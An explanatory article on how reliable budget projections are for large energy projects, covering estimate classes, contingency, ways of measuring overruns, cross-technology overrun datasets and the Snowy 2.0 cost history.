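# How Reliable Are Budget Projections for Large Energy-Transition Investments?

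## What a cost projection is and how its error is measured

A cost projection is an estimate of what something will cost, made before the money is spent. Energy investment depends on such estimates more than most kinds of spending do. The owner of a gas plant pays much of its lifetime cost through decades of fuel purchases, whereas the owner of a dam, a reactor or a wind farm pays most of the lifetime cost before selling any electricity. A shift away from fossil fuels therefore means spending money earlier, and governments, regulators and companies must commit that money based on projections that nobody can check for years. Nuclear plants and dams have often cost much more than budgeted, while solar panels and batteries became cheaper than most experts forecast.

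The term "cost projection" covers four kinds of estimate. A construction budget is for a single plant or power line. The developer and its engineers prepare it, and it has to hold through planning and building, which may take a year or two for a solar farm and more than a decade for a reactor. A finance ministry or a fiscal office such as the US Congressional Budget Office, which normally looks ten years ahead, prepares a subsidy forecast. This estimates the public cost of a tax credit or a guaranteed price, which depends on how many people claim and how much each receives. Energy agencies, academic modellers and panels of experts forecast the unit cost of a technology, such as dollars per kilowatt-hour of battery storage, typically ten to thirty years out. Climate advisory bodies, international agencies and consultancies estimate the cost of a whole transition, usually to 2050 or later,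 using the other kinds of projection as inputs.

Of the four, the construction budget is the easiest to test, because a finished plant has final accounts. A subsidy bill can exceed its forecast because more households installed solar panels than the ministry expected, which is a different kind of failure from a dam costing twice its budget. The net cost of a transition is even harder to test, because analysts measure it against a counterfactual, usually continued fossil-fuel use, whose actual cost can never be observed. Most of the terms used to describe error come from construction, so this discussion starts there.

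### From announcement to investment decision

The first public figure for a large project is often based on very little information. Christensen and Dysert (2011), in *Cost Estimate Classification System*, note that an estimator may know only the plant's type, location and capacity, and may take less than an hour to produce a number. Engineers then draw up flow diagrams, equipment lists and layouts, and update the estimate as they go. The owner commits the money to build at the final investment decision. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority's *Cost Estimating Guidance* (2021), which covers British public infrastructure, puts expected spending on development before construction at 3% to 5% of a project's total cost.

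Cost engineers sort these successive estimates into five classes. AACE International, their professional association, introduced the classes in 1997 to match the approval gates that process industries such as chemicals and refining had adopted. Christensen and Dysert set out the version for process plants, and Angelini, Fraizinger and Rothwell (2022) set out the version for nuclear power in *Cost Estimate Classification System*.

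| Class | Project definition complete | Usual purpose | Expected accuracy, process plants | Expected accuracy, nuclear plants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0–2% | Screening concepts | −20 to −50% / +30 to +100% | −20 to −50% / +60 to +200% |
| 4 | 1–15% | Feasibility study | −15 to −30% / +20 to +50% | −15 to −30% / +40 to +100% |
| 3 | 10–40% | Authorising a budget | −10 to −20% / +10 to +30% | −10 to −20% / +20 to +60% |
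| 2 | 30–75% | Control, or bidding | −5 to −15% / +5 to +20% | −5 to −15% / +10 to +40% |
| 1 | 65–100% | Checking, or bidding | −3 to −10% / +3 to +15% | −3 to −10% / +6 to +30% |

The low and high limits of each range vary because projects differ. At Class 5, a simple, familiar process plant might cost between 20% less and 30% more than its estimate, while a complicated one might cost anywhere from half to double its estimate. About 80% of outcomes should fall within the limits. The upper limits are higher for nuclear projects, partly because safety qualification makes equipment two to five times as expensive as its ordinary equivalent and, as Angelini and colleagues point out, it is hard to predict where in that span a given project will fall.

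A 60% overrun is therefore at the edge of the ordinary range for a reactor approved on a Class 3 estimate, with perhaps a quarter of the engineering done. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Cost Estimating Guide* (2018) recommends a stricter minimum for the department's own high-risk projects. It recommends a Class 5 estimate for the earliest decision and Class 4 for the next, but Class 2 before managers fix a single-figure baseline and again before construction starts.

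These ranges are guidelines and assume that the project's scope does not change. They apply after the estimator has added contingency, so a project with too little contingency starts with a worse range than the table shows. An estimate's class depends on how mature the design documents are, not on the project's schedule or public announcements. Christensen and Dysert add that a Class 5 estimate for a repeat of a well-documented plant can be as accurate as a Class 3 estimate for a plant with new technology.

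### Contingency, P50 and P80

An estimator first adds up the most likely cost of each item to get a base estimate. This sum is usually too low because costs have more room to rise than to fall. The Australian Department of Finance's *Defining P50 and P80* gives the example of earthworks that will most likely cost $5.0 million (200,000 cubic metres at $25 each), with a plausible low of $4.0 million and a plausible high of $7.0 million. The average of the three figures is $5.33 million, so the item needs a risk allowance of about $0.33 million even if nothing goes badly wrong. The estimator then adds the cost of possible events, such as bad ground or a change in the owner's requirements, each weighted by its probability. A computer simulation samples values for all these uncertain costs thousands of times and produces a curve showing the chance that any given budget will be enough.

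P50 and P80 are two points on that curve. A P50 budget has a 50% chance of being enough and a P80 budget has an 80% chance, but neither figure measures how far the cost might exceed the budget. In the department's illustrative project, the base estimate of $1,000 is at about P15, so a government that approved it without contingency would have about an 85% chance of overspending. The department requires P50 at the first of its two approval stages and P80 at the second. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Guidance Note 3B* specifies P50 and P90 instead, so two budgets from the same government can include quite different amounts of contingency.

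The accuracy of P50 labels can be checked, at least across many projects. If the labels were accurate, later estimates would rise in half of all projects and fall in the other half. The Australian Department of Finance reports that they usually rise, and attributes this to probable optimism bias (sincere underestimation) or to poor assessment of risks.

The curve also leaves out some severe risks. The Infrastructure and Projects Authority tells British estimators to include the median value of risk in the anticipated final cost, but to report "show-stopper" risks separately, since no sensible contingency fund would save a project from them. A P50 built this way is the median of only the outcomes in which no such disaster happens. That seems reasonable for running a single project but risky for planning a national programme, because someone has to pay for the disasters too.

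### Construction cost with and without interest

Developers borrow, or tie up shareholders' money, for years before a plant earns anything. Energy analysts therefore often quote an "overnight" cost, which is what construction would cost if the whole plant were built in one night and no interest accrued. The owner's actual bill includes interest, which is very sensitive to delay. On 1 billion of spending, spread evenly over the construction period and financed at 7% a year, interest adds about 19% if construction takes five years and about 43% if it takes ten. The all-in cost is 20% higher in the slower case, even though construction spending is the same.

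The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France went 80% over budget for construction and 140% over for financing, according to the planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg (2005) in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects*. His averages for transport projects leave out financing because comparable data across many projects are hard to find. Most large comparisons also leave it out, so they will tend to understate the owner's loss on projects that ran late.

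### The overrun formula and a worked example

The standard measure of error is simple:

Cost overrun = (actual cost − estimated cost) / estimated cost

A negative result is an underrun. Both inputs are less certain than they look. Researchers sometimes have to use a late forecast in place of the actual cost. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) includes three unfinished facilities and uses the latest estimate for projects that were at least 75% complete, with a warning that this may make the measured risk too low. The estimated cost is the bigger problem because every project has several estimates.

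Suppose a company announces a plant at 1.0 billion, when a general price index is 1.00. It approves construction at 1.6 billion, when the index is 1.10, and finishes at 2.4 billion, when the index is 1.32. In nominal terms, meaning without adjusting for inflation, the overrun is 140% from announcement (2.4 / 1.0 − 1) and 50% from approval (2.4 / 1.6 − 1).

To get the real overrun, we divide each sum by the index for its year. The final cost becomes 2.4 / 1.32 = 1.82 billion in announcement-year money, and the approved budget becomes 1.6 / 1.10 = 1.45 billion.

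| Baseline estimate | Nominal overrun | Real overrun |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 140% | 82% |
| Approval | 50% | 25% |

Both 140% and 25% are accurate overrun figures for this plant, so a critic can truthfully quote the first and its owner the second. In real terms, costs grew by 45% before approval and by another 25% after it, which multiplies the original estimate by about 1.82 (1.45 × 1.25). Over half of the real increase came before the formal commitment to build.

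The real overrun is the fairer test of an estimator, who can't be expected to foresee general inflation, but the nominal overrun matters to a treasury that promised a fixed sum of cash. The example treats all the money as spent in the final year, whereas a proper calculation deflates each year's spending separately. It also assumes that the 1.6 billion was in approval-year prices. If the company had already included the 20% inflation that followed, the real overrun from approval would be 50%, the same as the nominal one. The result also depends on the price index, because a construction index removes cost increases specific to building, which a general index leaves in.

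### Mean, median and pooled overrun

Cost overruns across many projects are commonly summarised in three ways. The mean overrun averages the projects' percentage overruns, giving each project equal weight. The median overrun is the middle percentage when projects are ranked by overrun. The pooled overrun divides total actual cost by total budget and subtracts one, so large projects influence it most.

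A hypothetical portfolio has three projects, with budgets of 100, 100 and 1,000 million. One small project finishes on budget, the other costs double, and the large one runs 10% over. The mean overrun is 37%, the median 10% and the pooled overrun 17%. If the last two results are swapped, so that the second small project runs 10% over and the large one costs double, the mean and median stay the same but the pooled overrun rises to 84%. Anyone paying for the whole portfolio needs the pooled figure, because the median describes a typical project and can be low even when a few severe overruns use up the money.

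Real data show much the same pattern. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Cantarelli, Molin and colleagues, 2012) examined 78 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects in constant prices and found a mean overrun of 16.5%. Results ranged from 40% under budget to 164% over, the latter for the first bored tunnel in the Netherlands. Only 43 of the 78 projects went over budget, so the median was among the smallest of those overruns and probably well below the mean. A companion paper, *Different Cost Performance* (Cantarelli, van Wee and colleagues, 2012), split the projects by size. Those with budgets under €50 million had a mean overrun of 18.5% but accounted for only 6.3% of the total overspend, while those above €225 million had a mean overrun of 10.9% and accounted for 49.7%. This split excludes, as outliers, two railways with budgets above €4 billion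 each, which together would make up roughly two-fifths of the pooled budget.

### Which estimate counts as the baseline

Project managers and researchers have disagreed over which estimate to use as the baseline. In *Megaprojects and Risk*, Flyvbjerg, Bruzelius and Rothengatter (2003) calculated cost overruns for two Scandinavian crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, and the managers of those projects objected. The managers wanted the baseline to be a later budget, drawn up after politicians had approved design changes (for environmental protection, for instance) and the project companies had taken charge. The researchers kept to the estimate at the decision to build because it shows whether the people deciding were well informed. Both choices are reasonable for their purposes, since a later budget is a fair test of a manager but is little help in judging whether the approval was sound.

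In the Dutch data, the measured overrun depends heavily on the starting date. For 37 of the 78 projects, Cantarelli and colleagues could separate the time between the formal decision and the start of construction from construction itself. Estimates rose by an average of 19.7% in the first period. During construction, costs fell by an average of 4.5% against the updated estimate, and 62% of the projects came in under it. A researcher who measured only from the start of construction would conclude that Dutch planners slightly overestimate costs. The sample leaves out 24 projects on which building began in the same year as the formal decision or earlier, so it describes only those with a distinct preparation phase. In the companion paper, each extra year of preparation was associated with about five more percentage points of overrun, while the length of construction made almost no difference.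 Cantarelli and colleagues caution that the causality is uncertain; difficult projects may take longer to prepare.

Measuring error from the formal decision leaves out earlier increases in the estimate. Dutch estimates rose by 63.4% on average between the first figure and the formal decision. A project with this average increase and the later 16.5% would finish about 90% above its first estimate.

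Politicians may also be committed well before they vote. Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, traced the decisions behind two Dutch railways, the Betuweroute freight line and the HSL-South high-speed line. Parliament formally approved both in 1996, but the researchers dated the actual commitment to 1992, when the government opened a planning procedure that made withdrawal practically impossible. Measuring from 1992 instead of 1996 raises the Betuweroute's overrun from 12.7% to 64.6%, and HSL-South's from 110% to 404%. Two well-documented cases can't show how common such early commitment is, and dating an informal commitment takes judgement. The same research group called such dating almost impossible across a whole database, and used the formal decision date for its 78 projects.

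Cost estimates for Norwegian roads grew early, as in the Netherlands. Welde, Odeck and Saxebol found average increases of 30% to 50% during early planning and a negligible overrun after approval. In *Cost escalations in the front-end of projects*, Welde raises the concern that if the early figures are wrong, governments may be choosing the wrong projects, and accurate budgets later will not correct that.

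The Grattan Institute's *The rise of megaprojects* measures overruns from the first publicly promised cost and reports a pooled overrun of 21%, or A$34 billion, on Australian transport projects built over two decades. An earlier article by the institute for The Conversation attributes 74% of the value of overruns to the 32% of projects that politicians announced before a formal budget commitment. Some of those projects may have been larger or harder, so the early announcement may not have caused the whole difference.

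## What databases of completed energy projects show

Most of the overruns described so far were on roads and railways, but researchers have also collected budgets and final costs for energy projects in five main datasets. In every dataset that compares technologies, nuclear plants have the largest cost overruns, dams come next, and solar farms and power lines have some of the smallest. The average overruns vary much more between datasets than this ranking does. Dams went 96% over budget on average in one dataset and 37% in another, and the reasons for that gap affect how far a planner can rely on any of these figures.

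### The five datasets

Sovacool, Gilbert and Nugent (2014) examined 401 power plants and transmission lines built in 57 countries between 1936 and 2014 in *Risk, innovation, electricity infrastructure and construction cost overruns*. Their *An international comparative assessment of construction cost overruns for electricity infrastructure* reported a total overspend of $388 billion and a mean overrun of 66.3%. Their *Construction cost overruns and electricity infrastructure* reported that three out of four projects cost more than estimated and only 39 matched their estimates exactly. *Cost Overruns and Financial Risk in the Construction of Nuclear Power Reactors*, by Gilbert, Sovacool and colleagues, later gave averages by technology from the same data.

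A Canadian public inquiry into the Muskrat Falls dam in Labrador commissioned another dataset. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2019) compares actual and estimated costs for 269 hydroelectric dams, and compares the dams with reactors, other power plants, transmission lines and transport projects. It measures costs in real terms, using the decision to build as the baseline.

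The consultancy Oxford Global Projects forecasts the cost of new projects from the outcomes of old ones. Its *Reference Class Forecasting*, an annex of slides for Britain's National Infrastructure Commission, covers 202 nuclear reactors, 193 of them with cost data.

In *Maintaining capital discipline in the rush to net-zero energy systems*, Greig, Techau and colleagues (2025) gathered data on more than 1,100 clean-energy and industrial projects. They could calculate cost overruns for 482 of them, all completed between 1980 and 2023. They measured overruns in real terms, using the final investment decision as the baseline. The dataset includes batteries, carbon capture and hydrogen made by electrolysis, but no dams or fossil-fuel plants.

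Sovacool and Hanee Ryu at Boston University published the largest dataset in 2025. It covers 662 projects in 83 countries, built between 1936 and 2024. According to pv magazine's *Nuclear power carries highest investment risk, solar shows lowest, say US researchers* (2025), the dataset includes power plants above 1 MW and transmission lines longer than 10 km, and more than 60% of the projects exceeded their planned cost.

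The table gives mean overruns, with the number of projects in brackets.

| | 2014 data, from Gilbert and colleagues | Flyvbjerg and Budzier | Sovacool and Ryu | Greig and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Budget; costs include interest | Decision to build, real terms | Planned construction cost | Final investment decision, real terms |
| Nuclear | 117% (180), median 65% | 122% (191) | 102.5% | (192) |
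| Dams | 71% | 96% (269), median 32% | 36.7% | – |
| Fossil and other thermal | 13% | 31% (124) | 9.7% | – |
| Geothermal | – | – | 20.7% | – |
| Carbon capture | – | – | 14.9% | (23) |
| Bioenergy | – | – | 10.7% | – |
| Hydrogen | – | – | 6.4% | (7) |
| Wind | 8% | 13% (53) | 5.2% | (65) |
| Solar | 1% | 1% (39) | −2.2% | (34) |
| Transmission lines | – | 8% (50) | −3.6% | (119) |
| Batteries | – | – | – | (10) |
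| All projects | 66.3% (401) | – | 40.6% (662) | 84% (482) |

The agreement between the columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the datasets overlap. The three groups have cost data for almost the same number of reactors (191, 192 and 193), so they probably describe mostly the same plants. Budzier worked on both Greig's study and the dam report, and two of Greig's other co-authors work at Oxford Global Projects. Sovacool led both of the broader datasets, and the 2014 data are public, so later researchers could have used them.

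### Dams and fat tails

The mean overrun of Flyvbjerg and Budzier's dams is three times the median because a few projects had extreme overruns. The worst was the Višegrad plant in Bosnia, which they date to 1980–1995 and which overran by 5,142%. Removing it from the sample of 269 dams would lower the mean by 19 percentage points, to about 77%. Part of the 5,142% may be measurement error, because converting spending into constant prices is especially error-prone for a period that includes Yugoslavia's hyperinflation and break-up.

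Other dams with large overruns also raised the mean. A tenth of the dams overran by at least 207%. Even if every dam in that tenth except Višegrad had overrun by exactly 207%, the group would still contribute 39 of the 96 percentage points in the mean overrun.

A distribution has a fat tail when extreme results are common enough to dominate the average. About half the dams stayed within a 34% overrun and about 80% within 104%. A bell curve drawn through those two points would put only 2% of dams above 207%, but the real share was 10%. A lognormal curve, which is skewed towards high values and often used to model costs, comes closer but still puts only 5% there. On either curve, an overrun as large as Višegrad's would practically never happen.

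Cost overruns have fat tails, so adding or dropping one extreme dam changes the mean a lot, even in a sample of hundreds of projects. Flyvbjerg's figure has changed. Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles* draws on his later and much larger database, in which the mean cost overrun for dams is 75%.

This is also the most likely reason that Sovacool and Ryu's dams have an average overrun of only 36.7%. That is close to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's median, as one would expect from a sample with few extreme cases. The mix of dams probably matters too, because Sovacool and Ryu counted plants as small as 1 MW, and the 2014 study found that larger dams had larger overruns. Differences in what counts as cost probably have the opposite effect. Gilbert and colleagues included interest in the 2014 data, while Flyvbjerg usually leaves it out. If Sovacool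 and Ryu also included it, their average should be higher than his, other things being equal.

A government planning several dams can budget far too little if it uses the median overrun instead of the mean. Flyvbjerg and Budzier calculate that adding 34% to a dam's estimate gives a P50 budget, which has a 50% chance of being enough. They note that planners often use P50 for a portfolio because they expect underruns to offset overruns. This works only if the mean overrun is close to the median. If the government builds many dams of equal size and adds 34% to each estimate, about half will stay within budget, but if the average overrun is 96%, the total bill will be 46% above the enlarged budgets (1.96 / 1.34). An 80% chance of staying within budget on one dam requires adding 104%.

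In the same report, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found no statistically significant difference between the overruns of dams and railways, although the mean is 96% for dams and 41% for railways. Extreme cases also explain this result. The test ranks projects by overrun, so a dam 5,142% over budget counts for little more than one 300% over. The worst dams are far worse than the worst railways, but an ordinary dam may be no riskier than an ordinary railway.

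### How reactors raise the overall average

Nuclear overruns also have a long tail, but even the typical reactor goes well over budget. In the 2014 data, the median overrun was 65%. Gilbert and colleagues report that a quarter of the reactors overran by more than 179%, and one by more than 1,200%. About 97% of reactors went over budget, compared with 77% of the dams in Flyvbjerg and Budzier's data.

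Oxford Global Projects grouped the reactors in its data into three designs. Pressurised water reactors keep their cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. Boiling water reactors boil the water and send the steam to the turbine. Pressurised heavy water reactors use water containing a heavier form of hydrogen.

| Reactor type | Projects with cost data | Mean overrun | Median overrun |
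|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised water | 128 | 95% | 47% |
| Boiling water | 46 | 179% | 119% |
| Pressurised heavy water | 19 | 160% | 115% |

Weighting each design by its number of projects gives an overall mean of about 121%. The consultancy found that Japanese reactors had significantly lower overruns than those elsewhere, and suggested leaving American reactors out of a general comparison group. The forecast therefore depends heavily on which comparison group a buyer chooses, and an average for "nuclear power" combines quite different records.

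Any dataset with many reactors will have a high mean cost overrun. In Greig and colleagues' data, 192 of the 482 projects (40%) are reactors. The mean overrun is 84% with reactors and 17% without them, so the reactors must have overrun by about 185% on average.

That 185% is hard to reconcile with the 121% that Oxford Global Projects found for what are probably almost the same reactors. Greig's mean overrun of 36% for projects completed since 2000 is also puzzling, because only ten of those 259 projects were reactors. If the other 249 overran by 17%, the ten reactors would have to average about 500%. If every older non-nuclear project had come in exactly on budget, the average for the newer ones would be higher, but the ten reactors would still need to average about 440%. One of the published means may have been calculated differently from the others. Reactors clearly raise the average, but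 the exact drop from 84% to 17% deserves some caution.

The drop is smaller in the 2014 data. Removing the 180 reactors, which had a mean overrun of 117%, lowers the average overrun from 66% to about 25%. Dams account for much of the remaining overrun, and Greig's dataset includes no dams.

### Why the pooled overrun is higher than the mean

Sovacool and Ryu's 662 projects cost $1.358 trillion against budgets of $812 billion, according to Power Magazine's *Beyond Traditional Controls*. The pooled overrun is therefore about 67%, well above the mean overrun of 40.6%. The two are related as follows:

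Pooled overrun = mean overrun + (covariance of budget and percentage overrun / mean budget)

The covariance is positive when projects with larger budgets tend to have larger percentage overruns, and here it must account for the difference of about 26 points. In a simplified example that gives almost the same two figures, a quarter of the projects cost double their budgets and the rest run 21% over. The mean overrun is then 41%. If that quarter accounts for 58% of the money budgeted, the pooled overrun is 67%.

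The Dutch transport projects had the opposite pattern, with higher average percentage overruns on small projects than on large ones. In energy, the most expensive projects include many reactors and large dams, which also have the worst overrun records. The 2014 dataset probably had an even wider gap between the pooled and mean overruns. Its projects represented $820 billion of investment and had $388 billion of overruns. If the $820 billion is the final cost, the original budgets totaled $432 billion and the pooled overrun was about 90%, compared with a mean of 66%.

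The mean overrun fell from 66% in the 2014 dataset to 41% in the 2025 dataset, but this does not show that budgeting improved. A larger share of projects with small overruns is enough to lower the mean, even if no type of project has become easier to budget. Both datasets start in 1936, so they cover mostly the same period. If Sovacool and Ryu had kept the original 401 projects unchanged and added 261 others, the added projects would have needed an average overrun of only about 1% to produce the new mean. They must also have revised some of the older data or replaced some of the projects, since the averages for reactors and dams both fell.

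### Project size

Sovacool and Ryu found that cost overruns were "particularly prominent in projects exceeding 1,561 MW in capacity", as quoted in Balkan Green Energy News' *Investment risk highest for nuclear power, lowest for solar* (2025). That capacity is about the output of the largest single reactors. Power Magazine also reports a lower threshold, at 1,280 MW.

To find a breakpoint, an analyst usually fits one relationship between size and overrun below a certain capacity and another above it, then repeats this for many capacities and keeps the one that fits the data best. This gives an exact number even when the data are rough, and a few large projects can change it. The two breakpoints are less than 300 MW apart, which suggests that the change isn't tied to one precise size. This result doesn't justify treating a 1,500 MW plant as safe and a 1,600 MW plant as dangerous.

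Size is also hard to separate from technology. Grist's *Wind and solar are much less financially risky than other power projects* gives the average capacities in the 2014 data: 1,865 MW for dams, 987 MW for nuclear, 710 MW for thermal plants, 39 MW for solar and 35 MW for wind. Very few wind or solar farms in such a dataset could be above 1,561 MW, so comparing projects above and below that threshold partly means comparing dams and nuclear plants with everything else.

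Comparisons within each technology are more informative. In 2014, Sovacool and his colleagues found that larger dams had larger overruns, but reactors ran over budget regardless of size. Larger thermal plants, wind farms, solar farms and transmission lines did better than smaller ones. In an article for Boston University by Laura Hurley, Ryu suggests that smaller, modular renewable projects may make budgets more predictable. The 2014 results are consistent with choosing wind or solar over a dam or a reactor to make budgets more predictable, but they give no reason to expect a smaller reactor to stay closer to its budget or to split a large solar farm into small ones.

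### Delay

Long delays and large overruns often occur together. Sovacool and Ryu found average delays of 35 months for nuclear plants, 27 for dams and 11 for geothermal plants, while solar farms and transmission lines finished on time or about a month late. Paul Day reports in Air Quality News that cost overruns jumped once a project's delay exceeded 87.5% of its planned duration.

Delay did not necessarily cause all of the extra cost. A design error can force builders to redo work, which takes time but would also add cost if they kept to the schedule. In data that include interest, part of the link is automatic, because late projects accumulate interest for longer. In the 2014 study, the link between delay and extra cost was clear for dams, reactors and transmission lines but much weaker for thermal plants and wind farms. Late solar farms tended to cost less, probably because panel prices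 fell while the developers waited.

Delays are also common on projects that stay fairly close to budget, so a project's delay is a poor guide to its cost overrun. When Greig and colleagues excluded reactors, the mean cost overrun fell from 84% to 17%, but the mean schedule overrun only from 51% to 39%. Among the dams Flyvbjerg and Budzier studied, 10% had extreme cost overruns and 6% had extreme delays, but only 2% had both.

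### Changes over time and between countries

Flyvbjerg and Budzier found no improvement in dam budgets over 60 years. For reactors, Oxford Global Projects found a barely statistically significant association between opening year and cost overrun (p = 0.048). The association disappeared when the consultancy grouped the reactors into those opened by the end of the 1970s, in the 1980s, and later.

Trends in the broader datasets are mixed. According to Grist's account of the 2014 study, transmission projects improved substantially with experience, while wind and solar improved slightly. Overruns on dams and thermal plants shrank until the 1970s and then grew again, and reactors got slightly worse throughout. Sovacool and Ryu found that cost escalation across all projects had declined since 1976, although it rose for nuclear and fossil-fuel plants. The overall average can fall even as some project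 types get worse, because developers build more solar farms and fewer reactors. The mix shifted this way in Greig's data, where reactors make up 40% of all projects but only 4% of those completed since 2000.

The same problem affects comparisons between countries. In Sovacool and Ryu's data, costs escalated 37% more in high-income economies than in low-income ones, and 74% more in North America than in sub-Saharan Africa. Power Magazine suggests that layers of oversight and changing regulations may add to cost risk in richer places. Differences in the kinds of plants built seem a simpler explanation. North America also had the worst record in the 2014 data, but once Sovacool and his colleagues excluded reactors, it did about as well as other regions or better. For dams, Flyvbjerg and Budzier found a mean overrun of 41% in Canada and 99% elsewhere, but with only 19 Canadian projects, the difference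 was not statistically significant.

### Cancelled projects, disclosure and small samples

Databases of completed projects leave out the ones that developers abandoned. Greig and colleagues acknowledge this survivorship bias and cite the many carbon capture proposals of the 2000s whose estimated costs rose until their backers dropped them before the final investment decision. Leaving out these proposals does not distort overruns measured from that decision, but it does hide how unreliable the earlier estimates were. Leaving out projects abandoned during construction is a more serious problem. If an owner spends $5 billion on a plant and never finishes it, there is no final cost to compare with the budget, so the average overrun excludes one of the worst possible outcomes.

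Researchers also depend on what companies choose to reveal. Greig and colleagues note that developers have no general duty to publish the difference between their approved budgets and final costs. To get data on power lines, Greig's team offered utilities the full anonymised dataset in exchange for contributing their own projects. The utilities that accept such an offer may not be typical.

Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues argue in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018) that voluntary disclosure makes measured overruns too low. Managers who keep good records may also run their projects well, and the records can help them control costs. Managers with embarrassing overruns have reason to withhold their data, while those who share can choose whichever estimate and final cost make their project look best. These explanations are plausible, but the data may also be biased in the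 other direction, because researchers use press reports and public documents too, and a notorious failure generates far more of those than a project that finishes on budget. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger.

Geographical coverage is also uneven. The 180 reactors in the 2014 data are in Canada, France, India, Japan, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, with none in China, South Korea or Russia. Greig's 482 projects include eight in Africa and four in South America.

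The samples for newer technologies are too small to establish an average. Greig and colleagues have cost data on seven hydrogen projects, ten batteries and 23 carbon capture projects. If one hydrogen project in ten has an extreme overrun, a random sample of seven has a 48% chance of containing none (0.9 to the power of 7). And if seven projects had a mean overrun of 6.4%, adding an eighth that cost double its budget would raise the mean to 18%.

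This makes Sovacool and Ryu's 6.4% average cost overrun for hydrogen hard to interpret. Sovacool told Hurley that the findings raised "a legitimate red flag" about a rapid expansion of hydrogen, yet the average is lower than for bioenergy or fossil-fuel plants. Delays may be a better reason for concern, since electrolytic hydrogen had the worst delays of any technology in Greig's data. The 14.9% average for carbon capture is similarly uncertain and excludes proposals that failed before construction. Neither average is a good basis for setting a large programme's contingency.

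Oxford Global Projects found no significant difference in cost overruns between first-of-a-kind reactors and later units, but it had cost data for only seven first-of-a-kind projects and warned that this was too few for reliable estimates. So the result cannot show that the first unit of a new design is no riskier than a repeat.

### The dispute over Flyvbjerg's data

In 2018, the construction researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui attacked Flyvbjerg's work in print. They used the word "myths" fifteen times, called his findings "fake news", and accused him and his colleagues of fooling people. They mainly criticized a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, but the dispute matters for energy because Flyvbjerg later used the same approach to study dams. Flyvbjerg and colleagues quote many of the criticisms in their reply.

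Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui wanted to measure overruns from the budget at the signing of the construction contract, arguing that using the budget from the earlier decision to build could inflate the results. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied, much as Flyvbjerg had to the managers of the Great Belt and Øresund links, that a later budget can be used to judge a contractor but not the decision to build. Their argument is the better one for a government deciding how much money to commit. But Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui are right that the choice of budget makes a large difference, as the Dutch projects showed.

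The disagreement over baselines is partly about causes. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) describes how Love and his co-authors divide researchers into two schools. "Evolution theorists" attribute overruns to changes in a project's scope as it develops, while "psycho strategists", championed by Flyvbjerg, attribute them to optimism and deception. If a city approves a two-lane tunnel and later asks for four lanes, an evolution theorist would say that the final cost and the original budget belong to different projects. Flyvbjerg would ask why the planners made no allowance for such a common change. The size of the overrun alone cannot show which school is right.

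Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that the 258 projects were not representative, and calculated that the sample should have included 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that the 2002 study had already reported that its sample was probably biased towards lower overruns. They added that a sample is large enough once its results are statistically significant.

Neither side's argument about sample size is convincing. The standard formula gives a sample of about 383 for an opinion poll with a margin of error of five percentage points, but it assumes random sampling. Adding 125 projects chosen in the same way would not have made the sample representative. Statistical significance doesn't either, because a large, biased sample can produce a highly significant result that is wrong for the wider population. Significance tests can show that overruns in these data are too frequent and too large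 to be an accident of a few projects, but not that the average dam worldwide overruns by 96%.

Another criticism was that differences in law, regulation and funding make it meaningless to compare estimates between countries. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that they compare percentage overruns, not costs, and that researchers can study those national differences as possible causes. This deals with differences in currency and price level but only partly addresses differences in the baseline estimates, because they accept that no international standard specifies how detailed an estimate must be when a government decides to build. One country may approve a dam with a rough outline and another with a nearly finished design, and their overruns will differ partly for that reason.

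Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also asked for the data to be public. Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed in principle, but said that their sources often insist on non-disclosure agreements. Gilbert and colleagues say that the data behind the 2014 averages are fully public, so a sceptic can check each project, remove doubtful cases and recalculate the result. Outsiders cannot check confidential records this way, which is a real drawback because a single wrong entry in fat-tailed data can change the average by many points.

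## What audits and inquiries found about hydropower projects

Auditors and public inquiries can often establish whether planners knew a dam's budget was too low, which databases of cost overruns rarely show. Both read board papers, risk registers and internal forecasts, and an inquiry can also question witnesses under oath. Together they can establish who knew what and when, and which assumptions failed. But each investigation covers a single project, usually one already in trouble, so it can explain that project's overrun but not show how common the same causes are elsewhere. Two hydropower projects, Snowy 2.0 in Australia and Muskrat Falls in Canada, have unusually full records.

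### Snowy 2.0's estimates since 2017

Snowy 2.0 is a pumped-storage scheme in New South Wales. It will use surplus electricity to pump water uphill from one existing reservoir to another, and generate power when the water runs back down. Snowy Hydro, which the Australian government owns, is building 27 km of tunnels and an underground power station between the reservoirs, so most of the work is in rock that nobody could fully inspect beforehand.

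Prime Minister Malcolm Turnbull announced Snowy 2.0 in March 2017 at an estimated cost of about A$2 billion. Renew Economy's *Snowy 2.0 fiasco*, a critical commentary, says the project was supposed to take four years and need no government funding. The later estimates below come from the Australian National Audit Office's *Delivery of Snowy 2.0* (2026), Snowy Hydro's *Securing the Future of Critical Energy Transformation Projects* (2023) and EconoTimes' *Snowy 2.0 Sets A$22.2 Billion Target Cost to Complete* (2026).

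| Date | Estimate | Maturity | Full operation | Stated reasons for the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | A$2 billion | Indicative figure, before the feasibility study | 2021 | – |
| December 2017 | A$3.8–4.5 billion | Feasibility study | – | – |
| December 2018 | A$6.1 billion, or A$5.9 billion without exploratory works | Final investment decision | May 2026 | – |
| August 2023 | A$12 billion | About 40% built | December 2028 | Pandemic, inflation, labour shortages, immature design, soft ground |
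| October 2026 | A$22.2 billion target, A$25 billion scenario | Machine tunnelling 65% complete | Late 2029 | Immature design, construction problems, low productivity, undercounted work, global cost rises |

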